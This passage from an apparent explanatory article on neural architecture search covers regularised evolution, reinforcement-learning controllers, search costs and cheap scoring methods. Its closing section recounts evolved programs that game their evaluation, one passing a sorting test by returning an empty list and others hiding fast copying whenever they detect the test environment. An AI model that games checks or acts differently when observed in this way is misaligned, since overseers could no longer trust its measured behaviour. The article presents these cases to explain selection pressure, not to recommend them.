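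A later test by a different team also got the best results by removing the oldest network. In *Guided Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search With Efficient Performance Estimation* (2022), Lopes, Santos and colleagues developed a variant of regularised evolution that mutates a parent several times, rates the untrained children with a quick estimate, and trains only the most promising one. They tried three removal rules on NAS-Bench-201, a table of training results for all 15,625 cells in a small search space. Over five runs per rule, mean validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.56% when they removed the oldest network, 91.30% when they removed the worst, and 90.59% when they removed the best.

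The gap of 0.26 points between removing the oldest network and removing the worst suggests a real difference, but five runs are too few to be sure. A t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The spread between runs was also much smaller when the oldest network was removed (0.05 points, against 0.23 for the worst). Removing the best network gave a poor result, which shows that discarding good networks is harmful in itself, so any benefit of aging has to outweigh that harm.

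### Theory on discarding the best candidate

Theorists call an algorithm elitist if it never discards its best-scoring candidate. Non-aging evolution is elitist for practical purposes, but regularised evolution is not. Most proofs about elitist and non-elitist algorithms concern much simpler ones, with a single parent and candidates that are strings of n bits.

*Plus Strategies are Exponentially Slower for Planted Optima of Random Height* (Lengler, Schiller and Sieberling, 2024) contains the result closest to the lucky-network argument. It modifies OneMax, a standard test problem that scores a string by its number of ones, by giving a small random fraction of strings a bonus of random size. The bonus stays the same whenever the algorithm scores that string again. The paper compares two algorithms that each make several mutated copies of a parent. The elitist algorithm keeps the best string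 among the copies and the parent, while the non-elitist one always replaces the parent with the best copy, even when that copy is worse.

The non-elitist algorithm gets close to the optimum in a number of evaluations proportional to n log n, about as fast as it would without bonuses. The elitist algorithm gets stuck on a string with a bonus. It could escape by finding a string with enough additional ones, but it usually first finds a string with an even larger bonus and often fewer ones. When the bonuses follow a normal or exponential distribution, the elitist algorithm's running time grows faster than any polynomial in n.

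A lucky training run resembles such a bonus, since a network keeps its score for as long as it remains in the population. The random size of the bonuses is essential, because earlier work had shown that with equal bonuses the elitist algorithm is slower by at most a factor of n log n. Scores in architecture search also have random errors, but these affect every network, not just a few. A population of 100 is also less likely than a single parent to get stuck on one candidate. Lengler and colleagues describe the earlier theoretical support for non-elitism as mixed.

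### Scoring the parents again

Another way to deal with a lucky network is to keep it and score it again. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, studied an elitist algorithm, which can keep its parent and scores it again every round, and a non-elitist one, which always discards it. They tested both on OneMax with noise that randomly flips bits before each scoring. Both algorithms tolerate errors in a constant fraction of evaluations and remain as fast as without noise, up to a constant factor, if they produce enough copies per round (a number proportional to log n). Discarding the parent therefore offered no advantage on this problem when the elitist algorithm rescored its parent.

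In architecture search, scoring a parent again means training it again. If a search limited to 20,000 training runs did this in every cycle, it could try only about 10,000 new architectures. Training every network four times and averaging the scores would halve the noise but reduce the number of architectures to 5,000. Regularised evolution instead retests a parent's design by training its mutated children, so the same runs also try new architectures.

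Repeated scoring can even make an algorithm less tolerant of errors. In *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, Antipov and Doerr (2024) analysed an elitist algorithm with one parent and one child per round on LeadingOnes, where the score is the number of ones before the first zero in a string of n bits. The algorithm can tolerate errors in a constant fraction of evaluations if it scores each parent only once, but if it scores the parent again in every round, it is efficient only when the error rate is at most about (log n)/n².

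In their experiments with 512-bit strings, the version that scored once always found the optimum when noise flipped an average of one bit in every 512 evaluations. The version with repeated scoring never found it within the time limit, and its best strings averaged 59% of the maximum score. When noise flipped an average of one bit per evaluation, the version that scored once still succeeded in every run at this length, while the other stayed below 10% of the maximum score.

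Antipov and Doerr explain that an inflated score is often easy to correct, because a string whose true score is that high is only a mutation or so away. Repeated scoring introduces another error: a good parent gets an unlucky score and a worse child replaces it. This counts against the claim that lucky candidates are a serious problem for elitist algorithms. But the explanation depends on mutations changing the score more than noise does, and on some nearby candidate having a true score as high as the inflated one. Late in an architecture search, a score inflated by 2.5 points may exceed the true score of every nearby network.

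Regularised evolution scores a design again whenever it trains an exact copy, and the copy may score badly by chance. The original keeps its own score, but the search soon removes it because of its age. If its only copy trained badly, the search may lose a good design.

### What aging costs when scores are reliable

If scores were exact, the top-scoring network would really be the best, and removing it would have no direct benefit. The loss to the search would depend on how many children the network had before it was removed. The table shows the chance that the best network leaves a population of 100 without having any children, or without having an exact copy. These chances apply when networks train one at a time and this one stays the best throughout its 100 cycles.

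| Sample size S | Chance of no children | Chance of no exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 95% |
| 2 | 13% | 90% |
| 25 | 1 in 80 billion | 33% |
| 50 | less than 1 in 10²¹ | 14% |

At the chosen setting of S = 25, the best network almost certainly leaves descendants, but its exact design disappears from the population about a third of the time. The search can still return that design from its history of evaluated networks, but can no longer use it as a parent.

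The dependence on S agrees with more general theory. According to the literature review in *When Non-Elitism Meets Time-Linkage Problems* (2021), standard non-elitist algorithms need exponential time when selection is weak and behave much like elitist ones when it is strong. This suggests that regularised evolution with S = 25 is closer to an elitist algorithm than its removal rule implies, because it discards its best networks but keeps their descendants.

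Real later proposed a simple model for studying how noise and population size interact, and *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026) studies it. The model represents each architecture only by its quality. A child's true quality is its parent's plus a random change drawn from a normal distribution with mean −δ and standard deviation 1, so most mutations lower quality. The child's observed score is its true quality plus noise with standard deviation σ. The algorithm picks each parent at random and removes the candidate with the lowest observed score.

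For exact scores (σ = 0), Lengler and Ravi prove that a larger population slows progress. Their simulations closely follow the formula

$$\frac{\text{speed with } \mu \text{ candidates}}{\text{speed with 1 candidate}} \approx \frac{1}{\mu}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

which means that a population of 100 improves only about 5% as fast per evaluation as a single candidate. The model has no dead ends, however, so a diverse population has no opportunity to prove useful.

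Noise reverses the ranking of population sizes. With δ = 5 and σ = 2, small populations progress several orders of magnitude more slowly than they would without noise, while larger ones avoid most of this slowdown. The best population size is above 1 and grows with the noise. A large population therefore gives some protection against lucky scores even when the algorithm removes the worst candidate, which may be one reason non-aging evolution works as well as it does. Lengler and Ravi have no proof for the noisy case and do not know whether the best size they observed would hold in the long run. They also did not try removing the oldest candidate, so Real's original conjecture remains untested in this model.

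## How a controller trained by reinforcement learning proposes networks

Regularised evolution makes each new network by editing an old one. Zoph and Le (2016), whose *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* made the subject mainstream, instead trained a neural network, the controller, to write each design from scratch. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Here the action is writing an architecture, and the reward depends on the resulting network's accuracy.

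### Writing an architecture one token at a time

Zoph and Le began by observing that a string of symbols, or tokens, can specify a network's layers and connections. In the simplest version, the string describes each convolutional layer in turn with five tokens: filter height, filter width, vertical stride, horizontal stride, and number of filters. For example, the tokens 3, 5, 1, 1, 36 specify 36 filters that are 3 pixels high and 5 wide and move one pixel at a time.

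The controller is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers (its hidden state) from each step to the next. At each step it outputs a probability for every permitted option, such as 1, 3, 5 or 7 for the filter height. The program draws one option at random according to those probabilities and feeds it back to the controller as input for the next step. The probabilities for a filter's width can therefore depend on the height just drawn and on the choices made for all earlier layers. Zoph and Le's controller was small, with two layers of 35 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, which can retain information over many steps.

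Layer tokens alone describe a simple chain. To add skip connections, the controller also makes a yes-or-no choice about each earlier layer. Layer *j* feeds into layer *i* with probability

$$\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(v^{\top}\tanh(W_{prev}h_j + W_{curr}h_i)\right)$$

where *h_j* and *h_i* are the controller's hidden states at the two layers, and *v*, *W_prev* and *W_curr* are weights that it learns. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. A network of 15 layers involves 105 of these choices. If each layer also has 64 combinations of filter height, width and number, there are about 5 × 10⁵⁸ possible descriptions, far more than in the NASNet space.

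Some of these descriptions don't work as networks, so the program repairs them with fixed rules. It feeds the image to any layer that has no input, sends any unused outputs to the classifier, and pads small inputs with zeros to match larger ones.

The program then builds the child network and trains it for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. The reward is the highest validation accuracy from the last five epochs, cubed. Zoph and Le don't explain the cube, but it makes differences between good networks count for more. An extra percentage point of accuracy raises the reward about 3.5 times as much at 94% as at 50%.

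### The objective and the REINFORCE gradient

Training the controller means finding weights that make its average reward as high as possible. Zoph and Le write this objective as

$$J(\theta_c) = E_{P(a_{1:T};\,\theta_c)}[R]$$

Here θ_c is the controller's weights, a_{1:T} is the T tokens of one architecture, P is the probability that the controller generates those tokens, and R is the reward. E is the average over all architectures the controller could generate, weighted by probability.

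The tokens are discrete choices, so accuracy has no slope with respect to them, but the controller's probabilities do change smoothly with its weights. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, had used this fact to construct a family of learning rules called REINFORCE. The gradient of the average reward is the sum of R∇P over all architectures, and since ∇P = P∇log P, it is also the average of R∇log P over architectures that the controller itself samples. The program can therefore estimate the gradient from a batch of trained children:

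$$\nabla J(\theta_c) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log P(a_{k,t} \mid a_{k,1},\dots,a_{k,t-1})$$

In this formula, m is the number of architectures in the batch, R_k is the reward of the k-th one, and a_{k,t} is its t-th token, whose probability depends on the tokens before it. Moving the controller's weights in the direction ∇log P makes that token more likely. The baseline b is a reference level for rewards, and R_k − b is called the advantage. The update makes a network's tokens more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below.

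Zoph and Le's baseline is an exponential moving average of earlier accuracies. After each network, such an average moves a small fraction of the way towards the latest result:

$$b \leftarrow \beta b + (1-\beta)R$$

Zoph and colleagues later used a weight of 0.95. If this is β and the baseline updates after every network, the last 20 rewards account for about 64% of the baseline. The baseline rises as the controller improves, so a reward that would have been above it early in the search can be below it later.

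Subtracting the baseline doesn't bias the estimate. Nagy and Boros (2021), in *Improving the sample-efficiency of neural architecture search with reinforcement learning*, give the short proof. The baseline's average contribution is

$$b\sum_a P(a)\,\nabla\log P(a) = b\,\nabla\sum_a P(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are. The proof requires that b not depend on the token the controller has just sampled. An average of earlier results meets that condition.

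### One update with numbers

Suppose that the controller has one choice to make, between operations A and B, and gives each a probability of 50%. It samples A, and the child scores 94% when the baseline corresponds to 92%. With cubed accuracies, the advantage is

0.94³ − 0.92³ = 0.8306 − 0.7787 ≈ 0.052

The controller computes its probabilities from two raw numbers called logits, and the probability of A depends only on their difference. The derivative of log P(A) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with respect to A's logit and −0.5 with respect to B's. With a step of size 1, A's logit rises by 0.026 and B's falls by 0.026. Their difference grows by 0.052, which raises the probability of A from 50% to about 51.3%.

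Now suppose B would have scored 90%. The table shows how the update depends on which operation the controller sampled, with and without the baseline.

| Operation sampled | Score | Probability of A afterwards, no baseline | Probability of A afterwards, baseline of 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 69.6% | 51.3% |
| B | 90% | 32.5% | 51.2% |

Without a baseline, every reward is positive, so the update raises the probability of whichever operation the controller sampled, even the worse one. A's logit moves by +0.415 or −0.365, depending on which operation is sampled. With the baseline, it moves by +0.026 or +0.025. The average movement is 0.025 in both cases, so the baseline removes nearly all the variation from sampling without changing the average.

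The 92% baseline works this well because it lies midway between the two scores. A baseline far above any possible reward would also keep the gradient estimate unbiased but would increase its variance. Williams's theory provides no way to rank baselines, although he reports a general belief that comparing each reward with past ones improves performance.

At this rate it would take roughly 65 updates to raise the probability of A to 90%. A real search is harder for two reasons. First, training is noisy. If A and B were equally good but A's child happened to score two points too high, the update would be the same. The baseline does not remove this noise, and only repeated samples can average it out. Second, each child receives a single score, so all the tokens in its string share the same advantage, and a good operation in an otherwise poor network becomes less likely. The controller can identify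 that operation's effect only by sampling it in many different networks.

Zoph and Le adjusted the controller's weights with a standard optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0006, rather than applying steps of size 1 to the logits. Because all the choices share those weights, an update for one token also changes the probabilities of others.

The search ran 100 copies of the controller at once to collect enough scores. Each copy sampled eight architectures, waited for them to train, computed a gradient and sent it to central servers that held the controller's shared weights. The copies did not wait for one another, so some gradients were computed with slightly outdated weights. With 12,800 architectures in batches of eight, the controller received about 1,600 updates.

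### Results on images and text

After each CIFAR-10 search, Zoph and Le took the architecture with the highest validation accuracy, used a small grid search to tune training settings including learning rate and weight decay, and trained it to convergence. The table compares their networks with two versions of the hand-designed DenseNet.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
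| Search without strides or pooling | 15 | 4.2 million | 5.50% |
| Search that includes strides | 20 | 2.5 million | 6.01% |
| Search with two pooling layers | 39 | 7.1 million | 4.47% |
| The same network with 40 more filters per layer | 39 | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| DenseNet | 100 | 27.2 million | 3.74% |
| DenseNet-BC | 190 | 25.6 million | 3.46% |

The 3.65% error rate depended a good deal on human decisions. For the 39-layer network, Zoph and Le set the positions of the pooling layers and had the controller design 13 blocks of three layers each, with smaller filter counts to choose from. The search produced a network with 4.47% error. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which made the network about five times as large and reduced the error by 0.82 points. The enlarged network was slightly more accurate than one DenseNet and 5% faster, but DenseNet-BC was more accurate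 with fewer weights.

Zoph and Le also altered the 15-layer network to find out whether its skip connections mattered. Removing them all raised the error from 5.50% to 7.97%. Connecting every layer to every later one gave an error of 5.56%. Having skip connections was clearly important, but the controller's selection of them lowered the error by only 0.06 percentage points compared with including them all.

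The second experiment searched for a recurrent cell, the small formula that a recurrent network applies at every step. The simplest such cell computes its new hidden state as

$$h_t = \tanh(W_1 x_t + W_2 h_{t-1})$$

where x_t is the current input, such as a word, and h_{t−1} is the previous hidden state. Zoph and Le represented more complicated cells as a tree that starts with eight combinations of x_t and h_{t−1} and merges the results in pairs. For each node, the controller chose addition or multiplication and one of four activation functions. It also chose where to connect a separate memory variable like the one in an LSTM. They put the size of this space at about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells and allowed the controller to test 15,000.

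The task was to predict the next word in Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The standard measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would produce the same uncertainty as the model's predictions, so lower is better. The reward was a constant divided by the square of the validation perplexity.

The best cell reached a test perplexity of 62.4 with 54 million weights, against 66.0 for the previous best model with 24 million. With 25 million weights, the new cell scored 64.0, so its advantage at nearly equal size was 2.0 points rather than 3.6. This smaller model was also more than twice as fast as the previous best model, which had to run its cell ten times per word.

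The cell also worked on tasks outside the search. It needed 1.228 bits per character to predict text one character at a time, compared with 1.243 for an LSTM of the same size. Zoph and Le then replaced the LSTM in Google's translation system with the cell, without retuning anything else, and the English-to-German BLEU score rose by 0.5, an improvement they call "not huge". The search covered only recurrent cells, so it could not have found the transformer.

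### NASNet and proximal policy optimisation

In 2017 Zoph and colleagues kept the controller but had it design cells instead of whole networks. For each of a cell's five pairwise combinations, the controller made five choices: two hidden states, an operation for each, and whether to add or concatenate the results. This took 25 choices per cell, or 50 for the normal and reduction cells together. The probability of a complete design was the product of the probabilities of its 50 choices. The controller was again an LSTM, with one layer of 100 units. Training updated its weights after every 20 scored architectures, or about 1,000 times in a search of 20,000.

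They also replaced REINFORCE with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had just introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the policy is the controller. PPO addresses a weakness of REINFORCE, which normally uses each batch of samples for a single step. More steps on the same batch would make better use of data that takes a lot of compute to produce, but they can change the probabilities much more than a few noisy samples justify.

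PPO compares the new probability of each action with its probability when the program collected the batch:

$$r(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{old}(a \mid s)}$$

Here π_θ is the current policy, π_old is the policy that produced the sample, a is the action (a token), and s is the situation in which it occurred (the tokens so far). The algorithm then maximises the average of

$$\min\left(r(\theta)A,\; \operatorname{clip}(r(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

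where A is the estimated advantage and ε is usually 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

In the example with two operations, A's child beat the baseline, so the objective rewards raising A's probability from 50% to 60%, where the ratio reaches 1.2, but no higher. If the child had scored below the baseline, the objective would have rewarded lowering the probability, with a limit of 40%. Taking the minimum matters when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. If other samples have raised an operation's probability to 75% although its own child scored below the baseline, the objective uses the unclipped ratio of 1.5 and still rewards lowering the probability. Clipping doesn't strictly limit the change, since other samples can still move a probability beyond the range through the shared weights.

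Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks with three runs each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping, it was −0.39, mainly because one task went very badly. Setting ε to 0.1 and 0.3 gave averages of 0.76 and 0.70, so the exact value mattered much less than whether clipping was used.

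Unlike robotics, architecture search gives a single reward at the end of each string and provides very few samples. Zoph and colleagues say that PPO was faster and more stable for their controller, but they don't show the comparison. Nagy and Boros later also switched to PPO in a weight-sharing search on CIFAR-10 and argue that it needed fewer samples. Their test had only 150 rounds of three children each, so it offers modest support for the choice.

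Zoph and colleagues trained the best 250 of the 20,000 candidates to convergence and picked the best of those, NASNet-A. Its largest version reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet. A much smaller network built from the same cells, with 5.3 million weights, scored 74.0%, against 70.9% for ShuffleNet, a hand-designed network for phones that needs about the same computation. A system for locating objects in photographs scored 43.1% on the standard measure when it used NASNet-A, 4 points above the previous best. The search had used only the small images of CIFAR-10, so these results show that the cells were useful beyond that dataset.

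### Memory in a population and memory in weights

Evolution and the controller use the same scores but store what they learn differently. Evolution keeps 100 complete designs, and each child is a copy of one of them with at most one change. The controller keeps no designs, only weights that make it more likely to choose some tokens after others. It starts every architecture from an empty string, so it has no parent to copy and its proposals aren't strictly mutations. Both Google teams returned designs that had already trained well, so their searches also had to keep a record of scores outside the controller. In White and colleagues' general outline of the method, the search instead returns a design from the trained controller.

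As the controller assigns higher probabilities to particular options, its new designs differ less from old ones. Suppose that the most likely option for each of its 50 choices has a probability of 90%, independently of the others. A new design then departs from the most likely options in five places on average, and matches all of them only once in about 200 samples. At 99% per choice, 61% of samples match all of them. An evolved child differs from its parent in at most one place throughout the search, whereas the controller makes larger changes early on and may make almost none at the end.

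The controller can also generalise from the networks it has tried. If networks with 5×5 separable convolutions tend to score well, an update can make that operation more likely in designs it has never proposed. Regularised evolution passes on a good operation only through the descendants of networks that contain it, and its mutations remain equally likely to introduce any operation.

Lucky scores should also do less lasting damage to a controller than to non-aging evolution, which keeps a lucky network as a potential parent. A lucky score changes the controller in one update, as in the worked example, and later samples can reverse the change. Aging limits the damage in evolution in a similar way.

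The controller can settle on an option too early. It rarely samples an option to which it has given a probability of 1%, so it has few chances to correct that estimate if it is too low. Zoph and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a small reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. The problem is less severe in regularised evolution because every operation always has the same chance of appearing in a mutation. Evolution also preserves a successful combination of choices exactly, while a controller has to learn the probabilities that reproduce it.

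### Searches with Q-learning

Baker, Gupta and colleagues described MetaQNN in *Designing Neural Network Architectures using Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the same year as Zoph and Le's search. Instead of a controller network, MetaQNN uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how good each action is and then mostly takes the best one.

MetaQNN builds a network layer by layer. The state is the current layer and its settings, and the action is the choice of the next layer. A table holds a Q-value for each state-action pair, which estimates the reward that follows from that choice. All Q-values start at 0.5. With probability ε (unrelated to the ε in PPO), the program picks the next layer at random; otherwise it picks the one with the highest Q-value. After training the network, the program adds the network's layers and accuracy to a list called the replay memory. It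 then draws networks from the list at random and uses their accuracies to update the table.

MetaQNN therefore learns from the same training run many times. Basic REINFORCE cannot do this, because its formula averages over networks that the current controller would generate, and older networks came from different probabilities. However, MetaQNN's table only works with a limited number of states and actions. *A Review of Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Deep Neural Networks Architecture Search* (2018) places MetaQNN among the searches for plain networks, which contain only conventional layers such as convolution, pooling and fully connected layers. The table also learns about each state-action pair separately, whereas a controller with shared weights can apply what it learns from one choice to another.

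### Reinforcement learning in architecture search since 2025

In their 2022 survey, White and colleagues no longer considered reinforcement learning prominent in architecture search, because evolution and Bayesian optimisation had beaten it in direct comparisons. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to pick the next candidate. Recent publications mostly treat the controller as an established method. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still lists reinforcement learning as a popular method, alongside random search, Bayesian optimisation and evolution. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes essentially the 2016 loop, except that the controller may now be a transformer instead of a recurrent network.

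*Neural Architecture Search for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), a specialised review, covers systems in which one network generates images and another classifies images as real or generated. The controller-based searches it discusses, AutoGAN, AGAN and MN-NAS, date from 2019 and 2020. AutoGAN designed only the network that generates images, while AGAN designed both.

*LLM-Driven Composite Neural Architecture Search for Multi-Source RL State Encoding* (2025) uses a language model to design networks for reinforcement-learning agents, so reinforcement learning trains the candidates rather than the program that proposes them. The paper classes the older controller-based search among "traditional methods". *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) again uses reinforcement learning to propose networks, through agents meant to discover architectures autonomously. It started from a prototype by the AI researcher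 Andrej Karpathy.

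## How candidates are scored and what cheaper scoring loses

Scoring candidates takes nearly all the computation in an architecture search. In regularised evolution, a computer produces a child architecture in a fraction of a second, then needs hours to train it. Researchers usually state the total computation in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day.

### What the large searches cost

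| Search | Processors | Days | GPU-days | Candidates | GPU-hours per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 K40s | 28 | 22,400 | 12,800 | 42 |
| Zoph and colleagues (NASNet) | 500 P100s | 4 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2.4 |
| Real and colleagues | 450 K40s | about 7 | 3,150 | 20,000 | 3.8 |

The 28 days come from a footnote by Zoph and colleagues, which gives the total as 22,400 "GPU-hours". This is a misprint for GPU-days, since 800 GPUs running for 28 days make 22,400 GPU-days. The other figures are approximate too. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) put the first search at 21 to 28 days and the NASNet search at 450 GPUs for three to four days.

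The processors also differ. The NASNet search used one-eleventh as many GPU-days as Zoph and Le's, but its designers estimate that it was seven times as efficient, which implies that one P100 did the work of about 1.6 K40s. At this rate, the NASNet search's 2,000 P100-days equal about 3,200 K40-days, so it used almost the same amount of compute as regularised evolution.

Even these totals reflect a scoring method that uses relatively little computation per candidate. If Real and colleagues had trained every candidate at the same size and for as long as their final CIFAR-10 networks, each would have taken roughly 80 times as much computation, and the search would have taken about a year and a half on the same 450 GPUs.

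### Measuring whether a cheap score gets the order right

A cheap score can be far from a network's final accuracy and still be useful. If it put every candidate ten points too low, tournament selection would choose exactly the same parents, since it uses only the order of the scores. Researchers therefore judge a cheap score by how well its ranking matches the ranking after full training. Their usual measure is Kendall's tau, which *AutoML* (2019), a survey of automated machine learning, writes as

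$$\tau = \frac{N_C - N_D}{N_C + N_D}$$

Here N_C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and N_D is the number in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Suppose full training ranks four networks A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a score that takes less compute ranks them C, A, B, D. Of the six possible pairs, two (A and C, B and C) are in opposite orders in the two rankings and four are in the same order, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33. In general, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is two thirds here.

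Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, used tau to measure how consistently full training ranks architectures. They drew 32 random architectures from the DARTS search space and trained each one twice on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. The two rankings had a tau of 0.48, which means that they ordered roughly 129 of the 496 possible pairs differently. A score that takes less compute and reaches a tau of 0.48 against one full training run would therefore predict that run's ranking as well as a second full run would.

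The figure is low partly because the architectures perform so similarly. Changing the seed moved an architecture's accuracy by 0.13 points on average. When Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the same space, accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. A little noise can reorder many pairs in such a narrow range, but a search that picks the worse of two close architectures loses little accuracy. Tau counts every reversed pair equally, so it can understate how useful a score is in practice.

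### Small networks and short training

Most searches score small networks and enlarge the winner, which helps only if the best small design is also among the best large ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by training another 32 architectures with 8 cells and again with 20. The rank correlation (tau) between the two depths was 0.54, and some architectures moved by up to 18 places. They conclude that changing the depth alters the ranking. However, rankings from two seeds at a single depth agreed no better. They used the same seed for both depths, but a deeper network has more weights to initialise, so chance could still affect the two runs differently. Noise may explain much of the reordering they attribute to depth.

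Language models provide clearer evidence. *STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues, 2024) describes an evolutionary search at the company Liquid AI, where researchers tried two ways of shrinking the candidates. One evolved a block of 8 layers and stacked copies of it to reach 24. The other kept all 24 layers but made them a third as wide. The researchers compared both with a search at full depth and width, after bringing all the winners to the same size. The narrow networks gave results similar to the full search but fewer successful designs, and the stacked blocks did worse than both. This suggests that layers at different depths need different designs, which a search over one repeated block cannot provide.

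Stopping training early, like shrinking the network, saves computation. For their 214 architectures, Yang and colleagues compared the accuracy at each epoch with the final accuracy. The correlation rose slowly and almost linearly, so there was no early point at which the ranking had mostly settled. Averaging the accuracy over several neighbouring epochs improved the correlation, and a search that stops early can do this with almost no extra computation. *FairNAS* (2019) cites an average tau of 0.474 for an earlier method based on incomplete training.

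Short training also introduces a bias, which is harder to deal with than noise. Suppose design X reaches 88% after 25 epochs and 96% after 600, while Y reaches 87% and then 97%. A search that trains for 25 epochs will tend to select X, and repeating the short runs will only make that choice more likely. Retraining the leading candidates for longer, as both Google teams did, can correct the mistake only if Y is among them.

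### Weight sharing, step by step

Pham and colleagues pointed out that the earlier searches trained each network for hours, recorded one number and threw the weights away. Their method, ENAS (Efficient Neural Architecture Search), keeps the weights and lets all candidates use them. It treats every architecture in the search space as part of one large network. For example, every candidate with a 5×5 separable convolution at the fourth node of a cell uses the same weights for it. On CIFAR-10 the search works as follows:

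1. The controller, an LSTM like Zoph and Le's, samples an architecture. The program runs 128 training images through the parts of the large network that this architecture uses, and updates only those weights. It then samples another architecture for the next 128 images, until it has used all 45,000 training images.
2. The program freezes the shared weights. The controller samples more architectures, and the program scores each on a small batch of validation images without training it. REINFORCE updates the controller from these scores, typically for 2,000 steps.
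3. The program alternates between steps 1 and 2. The CIFAR-10 searches made 310 passes through the training images.
4. The trained controller samples several architectures. The program scores each on one validation batch, keeps the best, and trains it from scratch.

An ENAS search for cells took 11.5 hours on one GPU and found a network with 3.54% error. NASNet-A had 3.41% error with fewer weights, but by Pham and colleagues' count, its search took about 3,000 times as many GPU-hours. They suspect that the gap in accuracy comes from step 4, because the NASNet team fully trained many finalists before choosing one, while ENAS trains only one.

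The scores behind those choices are noisy. If a validation batch also has 128 images and a network classifies 90% of images correctly, its score on a random batch has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. The controller can average out this noise over thousands of samples, but the final choice in step 4 depends on a single batch.

The shared weights are a more serious problem. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that they have to work for an average of many architectures, which keeps any single one from its best performance. A control experiment by Pham and colleagues suggests the size of the effect. Shared weights trained with a controller that chose at random gave an error of 8.92%, whereas a random network from the same space had an error of 5.86% when trained alone. A loss of about three points would do no harm if it were the same for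 every architecture, but nothing guarantees that it is. ENAS also gives more training to whatever the controller already favours, since the controller picks the architectures in step 1. An operation that looks good early on therefore gets more training and may look better still as a result.

Several teams have found that rankings from shared weights are unreliable. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) repeated the procedure on the same 64 networks with different random choices, and some of the resulting rankings correlated strongly while others correlated negatively. *SGAS* (2019) examined DARTS, which also shares weights, and concluded that the ranking during the search could not reliably predict final test accuracy. *FairNAS* attributes part of the problem to unequal training of parts of the large network and proposes training them equally. Even with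 unreliable scores, a search can still produce a good network if most networks in its space are good, and in Yang and colleagues' tests ENAS barely beat the average random architecture on CIFAR-10.

### Predicting scores with little or no training

A search can also train some candidates properly and use their scores to train a model that predicts the scores of the rest. In 2017, Liu and colleagues' progressive search began with very simple cells, fitted a predictor to their scores, and used the predictions to decide which larger cells to train. Pham and colleagues reported that the search used 100 GPUs for a day and a half, or 150 GPU-days. Selection only requires ranking the candidates, so a predictor can also learn to compare two architectures instead of estimating the accuracy of each, as in *Contrastive Neural Architecture Search with Neural Architecture Comparators* (2021).

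A predictor is most reliable for architectures similar to those it was trained on. A search is designed to move away from these towards the architectures with the highest predicted scores, and some of those scores will be high because the predictor is wrong. Training the most promising candidates and adding their real scores to the predictor's training data limits this problem but requires more training runs.

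Training-free methods compute a score from the untrained network, without using any examples. *LiteTransformerSearch* (2022) scores language models by the number of weights in their transformer layers, because larger models of this kind tend to predict text better. Counting weights takes almost no computation, but it gives two designs of equal size the same score. A search that used this score alone would build the largest network allowed, so the score makes sense only alongside a limit on running time or memory.

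### Selection raises whatever the score measures

Errors in a score that takes little compute matter more in a search than in a single measurement, because selection accumulates them. A design that gains half a point from a flaw in the score has more children, and they inherit the flaw. Some selection pressures come from how the search runs rather than from the score. Real and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that evolution on many machines favours networks that train quickly. If they are right, their search also optimised for training speed, which was not part of the score.

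*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of much stranger cases from researchers in evolutionary computation. In one, a system that repairs software by evolution had to fix a faulty sorting program. The test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order.

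The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to study self-copying programs that could not evolve to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off but then rose again, because the surviving programs did not copy themselves when given the test environment's inputs and copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

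Candidates in the NASNet space cannot do anything comparable, because they cannot detect a test or interfere with the scoring. They can benefit only from the difference between the score and the real goal, for example by learning quickly in the first 25 epochs. Candidates that are programs have more opportunities, because a program can contain instructions that the search's designers never thought to rule out.

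### The dispute over carbon emissions

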